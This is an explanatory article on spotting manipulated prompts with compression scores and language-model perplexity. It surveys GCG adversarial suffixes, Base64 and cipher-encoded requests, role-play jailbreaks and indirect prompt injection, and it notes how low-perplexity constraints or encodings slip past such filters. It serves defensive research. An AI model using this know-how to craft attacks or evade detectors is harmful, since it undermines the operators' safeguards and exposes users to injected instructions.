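# Compression scores and language-model perplexity as detectors of manipulated prompts

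## What do a compressor and a language model each measure in a prompt?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A chatbot produces its answer by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities. The text given to the model is called the prompt. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and to follow instructions from the developer and the user, but not instructions found in a web page. A manipulated prompt is input that someone has written or altered to make the model break its rules or follow an outsider's instructions despite this training.

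One way to detect manipulated prompts is to check only whether they resemble ordinary text, regardless of the requests they contain. A detector of this kind computes an anomaly score, which measures how much a prompt differs from ordinary text, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One family of detectors uses a general-purpose file compressor such as gzip and measures how much it shortens the prompt. Another uses a neural language model to compute how probable the prompt is. Both scores amount to a length in bits and are connected by a theory older than either kind of program, but in practice they can disagree.

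### Tokens

A compressor works on the raw bytes of a file, while a language model works on tokens, pieces of text that a separate program called the tokenizer produces. A token is often a word or part of one. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, in which they start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3.2, 200,000 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3.

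A tokenizer has a single token for a string only if that string was frequent in the text its developers used, so it splits unfamiliar text into small pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into 128 tokens. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens. The average number of characters per token drops from 4.8 to 2.1, and this ratio is a crude anomaly score that can be computed without running a language model.

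### Four kinds of manipulated prompt

Whether an anomaly score can work depends on what the attacker's text looks like. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes many techniques in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For anomaly scores, these techniques fall into four groups, with separate evidence for each.

Software can search for an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply when added to a request. The search might, for example, maximize the chance that the reply opens with agreement. Without further constraints, nothing in the search favors readable language, so the suffix tends to look like gibberish. An attacker can add constraints, and NIST mentions low perplexity (roughly, text to which a model assigns high probability) as one.

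**Encoded or enciphered text** contains the whole request, but written in Base64, in a letter cipher, or with digits in place of letters. This can succeed because a model's general training has covered such encodings, while its safety training has mostly covered plain language.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. People write many of them by hand, asking the model to play a character without scruples or forbidding it to refuse. These prompts are grammatical and often wordy. Attackers can also have another language model write and refine jailbreaks, and these are similarly readable.

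Models increasingly read web pages, emails and files for users. A third party can plant instructions in this material, an attack called indirect prompt injection, and the victim is often the user. The planted text may be an ordinary sentence that is out of place only because it appears in a document such as an invoice.

The groups overlap, since a planted instruction can itself be in Base64 or come from an automated search. None of them is defined by harmful content. A direct request in plain English for something dangerous is ordinary text, so its anomaly score gives no reason to block it. Stopping such a request depends on the model's own refusals or on a filter that classifies meaning.

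### Thresholds, false alarms and AUC

Zychlinski and Kainan found that a threshold of 2.92 characters per token best separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones for GPT-4o's tokenizer. For three other tokenizers, the best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.81. At 2.92, the detector passes the King passage, which has 4.8 characters per token, and flags its enciphered version, which has 2.1. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary prompts that the detector wrongly flags.

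Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If a service receives a million ordinary prompts and a thousand manipulated ones a day, a detector that catches every attack with a 1% false-positive rate will raise 11,000 alarms a day, 10,000 of them false.

Accuracy alone can hide false positives. The *Broken-Token* test set held 19,816 ordinary prompts and 101,844 encoded ones, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right 84% of the time. The reported accuracy for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 99.8%, which leaves roughly 240 errors. If all of them had fallen on ordinary prompts, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.2%. That is still good, but worse than "99.8% accurate" suggests, and in real traffic ordinary prompts outnumber manipulated ones.

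To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.43 to 0.96 for perplexity on individual hand-written jailbreaks. At 0.43, ordinary prompts had higher perplexity than the attack more often than the reverse.

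AUC also has a weakness, because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. If 5% of attacks score below every ordinary prompt and the other 95% score above every one, the AUC is 0.95, and some threshold catches 95% of attacks with no false alarms. If instead 5% of ordinary prompts (source code, perhaps) score above every attack and the rest score below, the AUC is again 0.95, but the detector catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

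The choice of test prompts can also make results misleading. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) is about a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but the data problem it describes applies to other detectors too. In the public data for one suffix attack, the prompts all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix, so a detector could have done well by recognizing the request. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffix. They tested twelve families of attack in all, and used separate ordinary prompts to set thresholds and to measure errors.

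### From probability to bits

A code can record which of several events happened by giving likely events short labels and unlikely events long ones. The ideal label length for an event of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. An event with probability 1/2 gets one bit, one with probability 1/8 gets three, and a one-in-a-million event gets about 20. If no label is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where each one ends, then the values of 2^(−length) over all labels add up to at most 1, which limits how many labels can be short. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) uses this rule, called the Kraft inequality, to treat code lengths as something very close to probabilities.

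An event of probability 0.6 should take 0.74 bits, but a label must be a whole number of bits long. Huffman coding, an older technique, rounds the length of each label. Arithmetic coding avoids rounding for each event by giving the entire message one label, a number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the message AIXI, written in an alphabet of three symbols, A, I and X.

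The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the three symbols in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25, so A gets the part from 0 to 0.45. Since the message starts with A, the encoder keeps that part and divides it again, using the model's probabilities for the symbol after an A: 0.2 for another A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X. The paper's appendix lists 0.3 for I at this step, but this is an error, because the interval it uses next requires 0.6. The encoder repeats the process until the end of the message.

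| Symbol coded | Probability given what came before | Interval that remains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 1.15 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.74 |
| X and then I | 0.07 for the pair | 0.322 to 0.341 | 3.83 |

The last interval is 0.019 wide, which is the probability the model assigns to the whole message. Any number inside the interval identifies the message. The encoder finds one by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1, recording 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper, until the remaining piece fits inside the interval. This takes seven steps and yields 0101010. The ideal length is −log₂ 0.019, or 5.7 bits, so rounding adds a little over one bit for the entire message. Stored as ordinary text, AIXI would take 32 bits. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions, checks at each step which symbol's interval contains the number, and recovers the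 message exactly.

The same principle applies when the alphabet grows from three symbols to 200,000 tokens and a neural network supplies the probabilities, so any model that predicts the next token is a compressor. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out that the code length the model achieves is very nearly the sum of −log₂ *p* over the tokens of the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each term of the sum is the surprisal of one token. A detector can add up the surprisals without producing the compressed file.

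Language models compress well because their developers train them to minimize average surprisal. Delétang and colleagues point out that this is the same as training them to compress as well as possible.

Conversely, a compressor that shortens a text to ℓ bits implicitly gives that text a probability of 2^(−ℓ). One can therefore use gzip to predict the next character by appending each possible character to the text, compressing every version, and giving the most probability to the characters that lengthen the compressed file least.

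### The shortest description, and why nobody can find it

Gzip might need 900 bytes for a prompt that a language model can encode in 200. The theoretical measure of the prompt's information content is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text and then stops. A million repetitions of "ab" have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. Vitányi and colleagues give the standard theorem that switching from one universal programming language to another changes the value by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the text.

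A constant term in a complexity estimate is harmless for a long file but may make up most of the estimate for a short prompt. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, criticizes a popular method for estimating the complexity of very short strings because it gives values below about 20 bits while neglecting a constant much larger than 100.

The more serious obstacle is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, use it to compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. This search program would fit in a few thousand bits, because it needs only a fixed amount of code and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. But the string it prints would by definition have no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

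Brute force fails for a related reason. One could run every program shorter than the text to see which of them print it, but some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow (the halting problem). One can still run all the candidates for a limited time and use the length of the shortest success as an estimate. The estimate never rises with more time, and it eventually reaches the true value, but Vitányi shows that no procedure can tell in general when it has done so.

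A real compressor gives an upper bound on a text's Kolmogorov complexity, because the compressed file and its decompression program together form one program that prints the text. Nobody can prove a matching lower bound in general. A prompt that compresses well therefore has structure, but one that compresses badly may either have no structure or have structure the compressor missed, and the score does not distinguish the two. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but gzip compresses them no better than random digits.

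*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a counting argument that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. Ordinary text compresses because it belongs to a very small, unusual subset of all possible strings. Vitányi suggests that the compressed size of natural data is not far above its true complexity, assuming that such data contain mainly the sort of regularities that a good compressor finds. That assumption is reasonable for novels, but attackers choose their own text and may choose regularities that the compressor is bad at finding.

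Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation *H* of some data *D* is the one with the smallest total L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*), where L(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the explanation and L(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to describe the data given that explanation. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) note in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that this is the same as choosing the explanation with the highest probability given the data, when code lengths are used in place of probabilities. Without the first term, the rule would always favor an explanation that simply contained the data.

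Language-model detectors leave out that first term, the size of the model, which can be very large. When Delétang and colleagues counted the parameters of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion of them, as part of its compressed output, a gigabyte of Wikipedia grew to about 140 times its original size. That total is useless as a bound on Kolmogorov complexity. Detectors can still leave out the model's size when scoring prompts, because the operator already has the model and one copy serves every prompt. The two kinds of score therefore measure different things. The gzip program is tiny, so the size of its output covers nearly the whole description. The language model's score measures how many bits it takes to encode the prompt using a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

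### Putting both scores on one scale

Compressor-based detectors usually report a compression ratio, which is compressed size divided by original size. Language-model detectors usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. The two numbers are hard to compare directly, partly because perplexity is an exponential and partly because it is an average over tokens, which differ in length. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) treats perplexity as a secondary measure because tokenizing the same text differently changes the units the model predicts.

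The conversion takes two steps. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits per token. Dividing by the average number of characters in a token gives bits per character:

bits per character = log₂(perplexity) ÷ characters per token

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the same formula for bytes. In plain English text a character is one byte, so multiplying a compression ratio by eight also gives bits per character. A file that gzip compresses to half its size takes four bits per character.

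For example, an ordinary prompt with a perplexity of 30 and 4.5 characters per token takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits per token, or about 1.1 bits per character. A garbled prompt with a perplexity of 5,000 and 2.5 characters per token takes log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits per token, or about 4.9 bits per character. The garbled prompt's perplexity is 167 times higher, but its code length per character is only about 4.5 times higher. Claims that an attack has a perplexity hundreds of times above normal can therefore be true but make the difference sound larger than it is.

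Perplexity can also understate an anomaly. If a third prompt has a perplexity of 30, like the ordinary one, but the tokenizer splits it into single characters, it takes 4.9 bits per character to encode, the same as the garbled one. A filter based only on perplexity would not flag it.

Another advantage of bits is that they can be added. If 50 characters of the garbled text sit inside a 5,000-character document that otherwise averages 1.1 bits per character, the document's average rises only from 1.10 to 1.14, which is too small a change to cross any sensible threshold. Detectors with windowed scores therefore score short stretches of a prompt and judge the prompt by its most anomalous stretch.

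Scores still depend on the tokenizer after conversion to bits per byte, although people often describe the conversion as removing that dependence. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested this with untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models would all score the same if bits per byte were neutral between tokenizers. But with two published tokenizers, both with a vocabulary of 200,000, the scores on the same English text differed by 0.88 bits per byte, nearly the full score of the ordinary prompt above. Bits per byte accurately measures how many bits a particular tokenizer and model need together, so a threshold in bits per character that suits one model should be recalibrated before it is used with another.

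The same model can give text different scores depending on how its probabilities are calculated. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) reports 0.66 to 0.93 bits per byte for four recent models with standard tokenization, and 0.53 to 0.76 for the same models with a character-level method.

### What each one brings to the prompt

With both scores in the same units, the remaining difference is the information available to the compressor or model before it processes the prompt. Delétang and colleagues cut a gigabyte of Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes, about the length of a long prompt, and compressed each piece separately. Gzip reduced them to 48.1% of their original size, or 3.85 bits per byte, while Chinchilla 70B reduced them to 8.3%, or 0.66 bits per byte. Gzip's figure improved to 32.3% when it compressed the file without interruption, because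 it could then refer back to earlier strings. A prompt contains very little earlier text for gzip to use in this way.

A compressor that starts with no knowledge of English can't learn what the language is like from a few hundred characters, even if it uses neural networks. Compressors can do much better when they have more text to learn from. Hurwitz and colleagues cite a public benchmark in which programs compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia and the size of the program counts towards the total. As of September 2026, the leader, which uses neural networks, had a total of about 97 megabytes, against 323 for gzip. That is not far behind Chinchilla, even though the total includes any knowledge of English built into the program.

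The knowledge gzip lacks is easy to see when it is used to predict text. Delétang and colleagues gave it 1,948 bytes of an encyclopedia article on the House of Lords and generated the next hundred bytes by converting its code lengths into probabilities. Gzip produced a jumble of letters and punctuation, while Chinchilla, given the same passage, produced grammatical sentences about peers and their titles.

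Prior knowledge also widens the gap between scores for ordinary text and scores for noise. On random data, gzip's output was 100.1% of the input size and Chinchilla's was 100.8%, so neither compressed it. Relative to input size, the output for random data was twice as large as the output for Wikipedia with gzip, and twelve times as large with Chinchilla. All else being equal, a wider gap leaves more room for a threshold. Confident predictions that turn out wrong can also make the output much larger than the input. A small network trained only on Wikipedia needed 224% of the original size to encode random data. Gzip's score has a ceiling because it can always store the data nearly unchanged, but a language model's score has no such limit.

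The enciphered speech shows how much the two measurements can differ. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives frequent characters shorter codes. A cipher that swaps each letter for another preserves the repetitions and frequencies, so the compressed size should hardly change. The tokenizer, however, splits the enciphered passage into more than twice as many tokens as the original. With an untrained model that treats GPT-4o's 200,000 tokens as equally likely, each token takes 17.6 bits, so the original takes 3.7 bits per character and the enciphered version takes 8.4, more than storing the characters uncompressed. This difference comes entirely from the tokenizer's vocabulary, which reflects patterns in ordinary text, before a trained model adds anything it has learned.

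An operator can give a compressor some of this knowledge by running it on reference text first, then counting only the extra bits needed to encode the prompt. This count is the prompt's conditional code length. After processing enough plain English, gzip would find strings in King's speech that match earlier text, but very few in the cipher.

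## How does a compressor-based detector score a prompt?

Gzip and the zlib library both compress data with DEFLATE, which replaces repeated strings with references and applies Huffman coding. A detector built on either one can only detect the patterns that these two steps exploit, and a prompt of a few hundred characters often contains very few of them.

### How DEFLATE shortens a text

*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) describes a compressor that reads a text in order and checks at each position whether the next three bytes have occurred recently. If they have, it finds the longest match it can and replaces the repeated string with its length (3 to 258 bytes) and the distance back to the earlier copy (at most 32,768 bytes, a 32 KB window). If there is no match, it writes one byte unchanged, called a literal, and moves to the next.

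Huffman coding then turns the literals and number pairs into bits. The compressor can fit a code to the data, with short codes for the most common symbols, but it must then store the code table with the data. Or it can use a fixed table, which is part of the format and takes no space. In the fixed table, every character of plain English takes 8 bits, the same as in the original file, so only repetition saves space. If neither option helps, the compressor can store the data unchanged with five extra bytes per block.

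With DEFLATE's fixed table, a reference to a ten-character string 100 bytes earlier takes 17 bits, 7 for the length and 10 for the distance, instead of 80. A reference to a three-character string that last occurred 20,000 bytes earlier takes 25 bits, one more than writing out the three characters. DEFLATE therefore saves the most on long strings that recur nearby. It cannot use predictability that comes from meaning. A language model gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is", but DEFLATE saves nothing on the word unless all or much of it has already appeared.

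### The compression ratio

The simplest compressor-based score is the compression ratio:

compression ratio = C(x) ÷ |x|

A compressor-based detector scores a prompt x by the ratio C(x)/|x|, where C(x) is the prompt's compressed size in bytes and |x| is its original size. It flags prompts with a high ratio, because gibberish has few repeated strings and uses many different characters about equally often, so it compresses poorly. The detector needs a threshold but no training or reference text.

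Deutsch reports that English text usually compresses by a factor of 2.5 to 3, a ratio of 0.33 to 0.40. That holds for long files. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip's ratio was already 0.48 on 2,048-byte pieces of Wikipedia. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) reports a gzip ratio of 0.785, or 6.3 bits per character, on the still shorter items in AG News, a standard collection of short news texts. A small language model with 169 million parameters reached 0.248, or 2.0 bits per character, not counting the size of the model.

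A string of characters picked uniformly at random from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard needs log₂ 95 ≈ 6.6 bits per character, a ratio of 0.82. Gzip's score for real news is only 0.3 bits below that. This comparison slightly understates the gap, because the news figure includes gzip's overhead and the random figure doesn't. Gzip would score a short random string above 6.6 bits per character, and clearly above news of the same length.

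Few attacks consist of uniformly random characters. Base64 uses 64 characters, so a Huffman code can store each 8-bit character in at most about 6 bits, a ratio of 0.75 before overhead. Overhead raises the ratio more for short texts, so a long request in Base64 can get a lower score than a short news item. Adversarial suffixes are usually strings of tokens, many of them words or parts of words, so their letter frequencies are closer to those of English than the frequencies in random typing are.

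#### A prompt of 100 characters

On very short prompts, much of the compressed file is overhead. Gzip adds a 10-byte header and an 8-byte trailer that holds a checksum and the original length (Deutsch, 1996, *GZIP file format specification version 4.3*). The zlib format adds six bytes (zlib, *Technical Details*).

For 100 random characters with no repeated string of three or more, DEFLATE with its fixed table needs 3 bits to open the block, 800 for the characters and 7 to mark the end, a total of 810 bits, or 102 bytes after rounding up. For 100 characters of ordinary English, a fitted Huffman code might average a little over 4 bits per character, but its code table adds perhaps 25 to 30 bytes. The total is around 80 bytes, give or take a few for chance repetitions.

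| Size in bytes | 100 characters of English (estimate) | 100 random characters |
|---|---|---|
| DEFLATE data only | 80 | 102 |
| zlib format | 86 | 108 |
| gzip format | 98 | 120 |

So gzip saves almost nothing on an ordinary 100-character prompt, which has a compression ratio of 0.98. The 18 bytes of header and trailer don't by themselves make English look like random text of the same length, because gzip adds them to both. They distort scores more when prompts differ in length. For 2,000 random characters, the header, trailer and code table are spread over twenty times as much text, and the ratio is about 0.86. Any single threshold that catches this long gibberish will also flag the ordinary short prompt.

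An operator can subtract the 18 bytes or set a different threshold for each length, but 100 characters still contain few repetitions, and the code table still takes up many bytes relative to the text. Using longer stretches doesn't solve this, because a detector has to score short windows to keep the surrounding text from diluting a short suffix. The plain ratio works worst on those short windows.

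### Priming the compressor with ordinary prompts

The obvious remedy is to give the compressor something to refer back to and use the conditional code length as the score. If B is a body of ordinary prompts and Bx is the same text with the new prompt x added at the end, the formula is

conditional code length = C(Bx) − C(B)

The header and trailer appear in both terms and cancel. Most of the code table's size cancels too, because a table fitted to B usually also works for an ordinary x. To compare prompts of different lengths, a detector can divide the result by |x|.

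The larger benefit comes from the references. Suppose x begins with "Can you explain how to " (23 characters with the final space), and the same words occur in B, 10,000 bytes back. With the fixed table, a reference takes 26 bits instead of 184. Gibberish has almost no matches in B. It may take more bits than it would alone, because a table fitted to ordinary prompts gives long codes, of up to 15 bits, to characters that are rare in them. Priming thus lowers the score of ordinary prompts but leaves the score of gibberish unchanged or raises it.

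Conditioning on B also changes what the score measures. The plain ratio depends on how repetitive a prompt is, while the conditional code length depends on how much the prompt shares with B. If B contains only English conversation, a question in Finnish or a page of source code will have nearly as long a code as an attack, and the operator will have to add such text to B to avoid false alarms. Gzip leaves little room for this because it can only match text within the previous 32 KB, so it uses only the last part of B, about 65 prompts of 500 characters.

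If the operator also has a collection A of known attacks, the detector can also compute C(Ax) − C(A) and assign the prompt to the collection where it adds less to the compressed length. The 2026 survey by Hurwitz and colleagues describes this as a general recipe for classification, with one body of text per class. Since code lengths correspond to probabilities, the rule chooses the class under which the prompt is more probable. It should do well against jailbreaks that people copy from one another, because the compressor can encode a copied passage as a few long references to A. A is of little help against a new attack with new wording.

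#### Trained dictionaries

Compressing B again for every prompt is wasteful. Zstandard, an open-source compressor that Facebook released in 2016, offers a more convenient way to prime. A training program collects common patterns from sample texts and saves them in a dictionary file, which zstandard loads before compressing. Facebook (2021) describes the improvement on small data as drastic. Python's standard library includes functions to train and load these dictionaries, so such a detector needs very little code.

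With a dictionary trained on ordinary prompts, the compressed size of x is already a conditional code length (apart from zstandard's small overhead), so no subtraction is needed. Mintlify's *Dictionary Training* notes that the gains come mostly in the first few kilobytes, after which the compressor can refer to earlier parts of the text. Most prompts are shorter than that. The guide also warns that no dictionary is universal and advises training one for each type of data. A detector depends on this specificity, because a dictionary that helped every text equally would not separate ordinary prompts from attacks.

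### Normalized compression distance

The third score treats the prompt and the reference text as equals and measures how little they have in common. For two texts x and y, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

where xy is the two texts joined together. The numerator is the number of extra bytes needed for the text with the larger compressed size once the compressor has processed the other. Dividing by that text's own compressed size gives a number near 0 if the texts are nearly the same and near 1 if they share nothing. The survey by Hurwitz and colleagues illustrates this with toy sizes. The strings "ababa" and "babab" take 4 bytes each and 5 together, so their distance is (5 − 4) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The string "abcefg" takes 5 bytes alone and 8 together with "ababa", a distance of (8 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.80.

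A detector based on normalized compression distance (NCD) usually stores labeled examples and compares each new prompt with all of them. It then gives the prompt the most common label among the closest few examples, a method called *k* nearest neighbors. Scoring a prompt this way takes one compression per stored example, while a detector based on conditional code length needs only one per class.

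The NCD formula works badly when two texts differ greatly in size, so it is poorly suited to comparing a prompt with the whole of B. Suppose B compresses to 10,000 bytes. An ordinary prompt takes 98 bytes alone and adds 40 when it follows B, while a garbled one takes 120 alone and adds 105. The conditional code lengths, 40 and 105 bytes, are easy to tell apart, but the NCDs, 0.9942 and 0.9985, are both close to 1 because having the prompt barely helps to compress B.

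Hurwitz and colleagues prove in the survey that if all the reference texts have the same compressed size, the one with the smallest NCD for a given prompt also has the smallest conditional code length. Both scores therefore assign the prompt to the same class. The proof doesn't cover anomaly scores, where the reference text stays the same and the prompts vary. The example above shows how much the two scores can differ in that case.

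Real compressors also make NCD behave oddly on very short strings. *Tiny, Hardware-Independent, Compression-based Classification* (Meyers, MacSween and colleagues, 2026) shows that NCD isn't a true distance in the mathematical sense. With gzip, the letter A has a distance of 1/21, or about 0.05, from itself instead of 0, because one A takes 21 bytes, header and trailer included, and two take 22. The string "AAAA" has a distance of −0.04 from itself, because the doubled string compresses to a smaller file than the single one. The order of the texts also matters, since "AA" followed by "BAA" gives 0.13 and the reverse order gives 0.04. A difference of a byte or so hardly matters for a 2,000-character prompt, but it can change which stored example is nearest to a 50-character prompt.

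### The design choices, and how well they work on text

The survey sorts all such methods by four choices: the compressor, the context it receives (a single example, a whole class or a trained dictionary), the measure computed from the compressed sizes, and the rule that turns the measure into a decision. The plain ratio uses no context. Researchers used such methods long before chatbots, and the survey cites a 2005 analysis of computer worms and a 2006 spam filter, among others.

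Hurwitz and colleagues tested how much the choices matter by running gzip, bzip2, LZMA and zstandard with many combinations of the other three choices. On text, the task was to sort AG News items by topic. The baselines were three standard classifiers that use counts of words and word pairs, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection. The figures below are the share of items that the best compressor-based configuration and the best baseline configuration classified correctly.

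| Training data | Best compression method | Its accuracy | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item per topic | NCD | 0.344 | 0.314 |
| 5 items per topic | Conditional code length | 0.426 | 0.436 |
| 10 items per topic | Conditional code length | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| 1,000 items in total | Conditional code length | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| All training items | Conditional code length | 0.906 | 0.927 |

Compression performs about as well as the baselines but doesn't beat them. The standard errors are as large as 0.024, so the differences in the first four rows could be due to chance. The baseline's lead of 2.1 percentage points with all the training data is more reliable because it was measured on the complete test set. The table may also slightly overstate how well compression compares, since it shows the best configuration from each side and there were many more compression methods than baselines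 to choose from.

The choice of compression method matters more than whether compression is used at all. The survey's baseline is gzip with NCD and the single nearest neighbor, which a 2023 paper by other researchers had popularized. With the same training data, the best configuration was up to 17 percentage points more accurate than this baseline on AG News. A disappointing result from gzip and NCD is therefore weak evidence against compressor-based detection in general. Speed isn't an obstacle, since the best method with full training data took 1.2 milliseconds per item on a laptop processor.

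Compression did much better on malware. On a collection of Android apps, it scored 0.936 with all the training data, against 0.852 for the baselines, and 0.702 against 0.436 with five examples per class. The survey attributes this to a lack of good ways to turn program files into features, which a compressor doesn't need because it finds repeated byte strings of any length. Prompts seem closer to the news items, because word counts represent text easily and effectively. Encoded prompts may be an exception, since they have no words to count.

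### Does better compression give better classification?

Normalized compression distance (NCD) approximates an ideal distance defined with Kolmogorov complexity. In theory, a compressor that gets closer to the shortest description of a text should approximate that distance better, so replacing gzip with a language model should improve every detector based on NCD.

The 2024 study by Hurwitz and colleagues tested this on three collections, AG News, 20News (posts from online discussion groups) and DBpedia (short encyclopedia descriptions). The task was again to sort texts by topic using NCD and nearest neighbors. The researchers drew 5, 10, 50 or 100 labeled examples per class, classified 100 test items, and repeated each setting five times. The neural compressor combined arithmetic coding with RWKV 169M, the small language model whose ratio on AG News appears above. The other compressors were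 gzip, zstandard and LZMA.

| Collection | Ratio with RWKV 169M | Ratio with gzip | Ratio with zstandard | Ratio with LZMA | Accuracy of RWKV against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.248 | 0.785 | 0.743 | 1.070 | higher |
| 20News | 0.204 | 0.593 | 0.596 | 0.685 | about the same |
| DBpedia | 0.248 | 0.824 | 0.785 | 1.115 | lower |

The neural model, RWKV, compressed all three collections far better than gzip but classified only one of them, AG News, better. Its compression ratio was the same on AG News and DBpedia, and gzip's was similar on both, so compression can't explain why RWKV did better than gzip on AG News and worse on DBpedia. Two other small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, showed the same pattern, so it isn't peculiar to RWKV.

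LZMA fits the theory just as poorly. Its overhead made the compressed AG News and DBpedia texts longer than the originals, yet it classified about as well as gzip and zstandard. One reason may be that NCD subtracts one compressed size from another, which cancels much of any constant overhead in the numerator.

The same three researchers published a follow-up in 2025, *Large Language Models and Normalized Compression Distance: Better compression yet worse accuracy*, which also used larger models, including Llama 3. In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues sum up both studies by describing language models as unpredictable for this purpose. They suspect that the joined text xy causes the problem. Two unrelated news items run together are unlike anything in the model's training data, which may make the model worse at using the first to predict the second.

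Better compression seems to help a little when the method stays the same. Zstandard has a setting that trades speed for better compression, and raising it from level 3 to level 15 improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations in the survey, by 1.6 percentage points on average.

These results are evidence against putting a language model into the NCD formula to detect manipulated prompts. They provide much less evidence about using the model's code length for the prompt itself, because perplexity doesn't depend on a connection between two texts. NCD depends on how much one text helps compress another, and a model can predict each text very well while making poor use of their connection. All three collections also contain only ordinary text, so the task was to tell topics apart, whereas a detector has to tell ordinary text from manipulated prompts.

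### A content filter based on NCD

Meyers and colleagues propose the application closest to moderation, a content filter small enough to train and run on a user's own device. They want to protect privacy, and a filter that needs only a few examples can learn from one person's messages without sending them to a company.

They tested it on four public collections: text messages labeled as spam or not, Twitter posts labeled by whether the account was a suspected bot, records of malicious and harmless software activity, and network traffic from attacks and normal use. They wrote each row of numerical data as a string and compressed it. The compressors were gzip, bz2 and brotli. Besides using nearest neighbors, they trained two standard classifiers on a similarity score, exp(−NCD² ÷ λ). The score is 1 at distance zero and falls toward 0 as the distance grows, at a rate controlled by λ.

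On 200 held-out samples, NCD was significantly more accurate than the baselines, and the classifiers that used the similarity score often beat nearest neighbors. Meyers and colleagues also cut the running time roughly in half, mainly by computing the distance between two texts once and using it in both directions. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy, even though NCD depends on the order of the two texts.

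However, the baselines were weak. One was the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. The other two count the positions at which two strings differ, with and without an adjustment for length. All three measures rate two spam messages as very different if they contain the same sales pitch in a different order, so a method that finds shared phrases wherever they occur should easily outperform them. Meyers and colleagues did not compare NCD with a classifier based on word counts, a type that slightly outperformed compression on AG News.

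The test also used only 200 samples, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The researchers balanced the classes before training and testing, which makes accuracy easier to interpret but doesn't show how many false alarms the filter would raise in real traffic, where most messages are harmless. None of the four collections contained prompts written for a language model.

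## How does a perplexity-based detector work, and what does it catch?

A perplexity-based detector runs a language model over the prompt, records the surprisal of each token, and combines these values into a score. Unlike gzip, the model needs no priming text. Designs differ mainly in how they combine the values. The simplest averages them over the whole prompt, while later designs look for the part where surprisal is high.

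The score can come from a much smaller model than the one that answers the user. Zychlinski and Kainan mention a version that replaces the neural network with a lookup table of short token sequences. The check adds little processing time. In a timing test in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Llama 2 took 394 seconds to process a set of ordinary prompts, and 412 with a perplexity check.

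### One threshold for the whole prompt

The method dates from 2023, when researchers published GCG, a program that automatically searches for adversarial suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested whether GPT-2 could detect these suffixes in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 after training it mainly on web pages that people had filtered for quality.

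Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG for 50 hours on one data-center chip and obtained 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the real attacks were above 200. The exceptions still contained GCG's starting text, a row of twenty exclamation marks, and scored below 18 because a repeated character is easy to predict. They didn't work as attacks, but they show that text can look bizarre to a person and still have low perplexity.

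The researchers compared the attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including conversations with GPT-4, questions about encyclopedia passages and requests for code. Some of these prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, so no threshold could separate the two groups completely.

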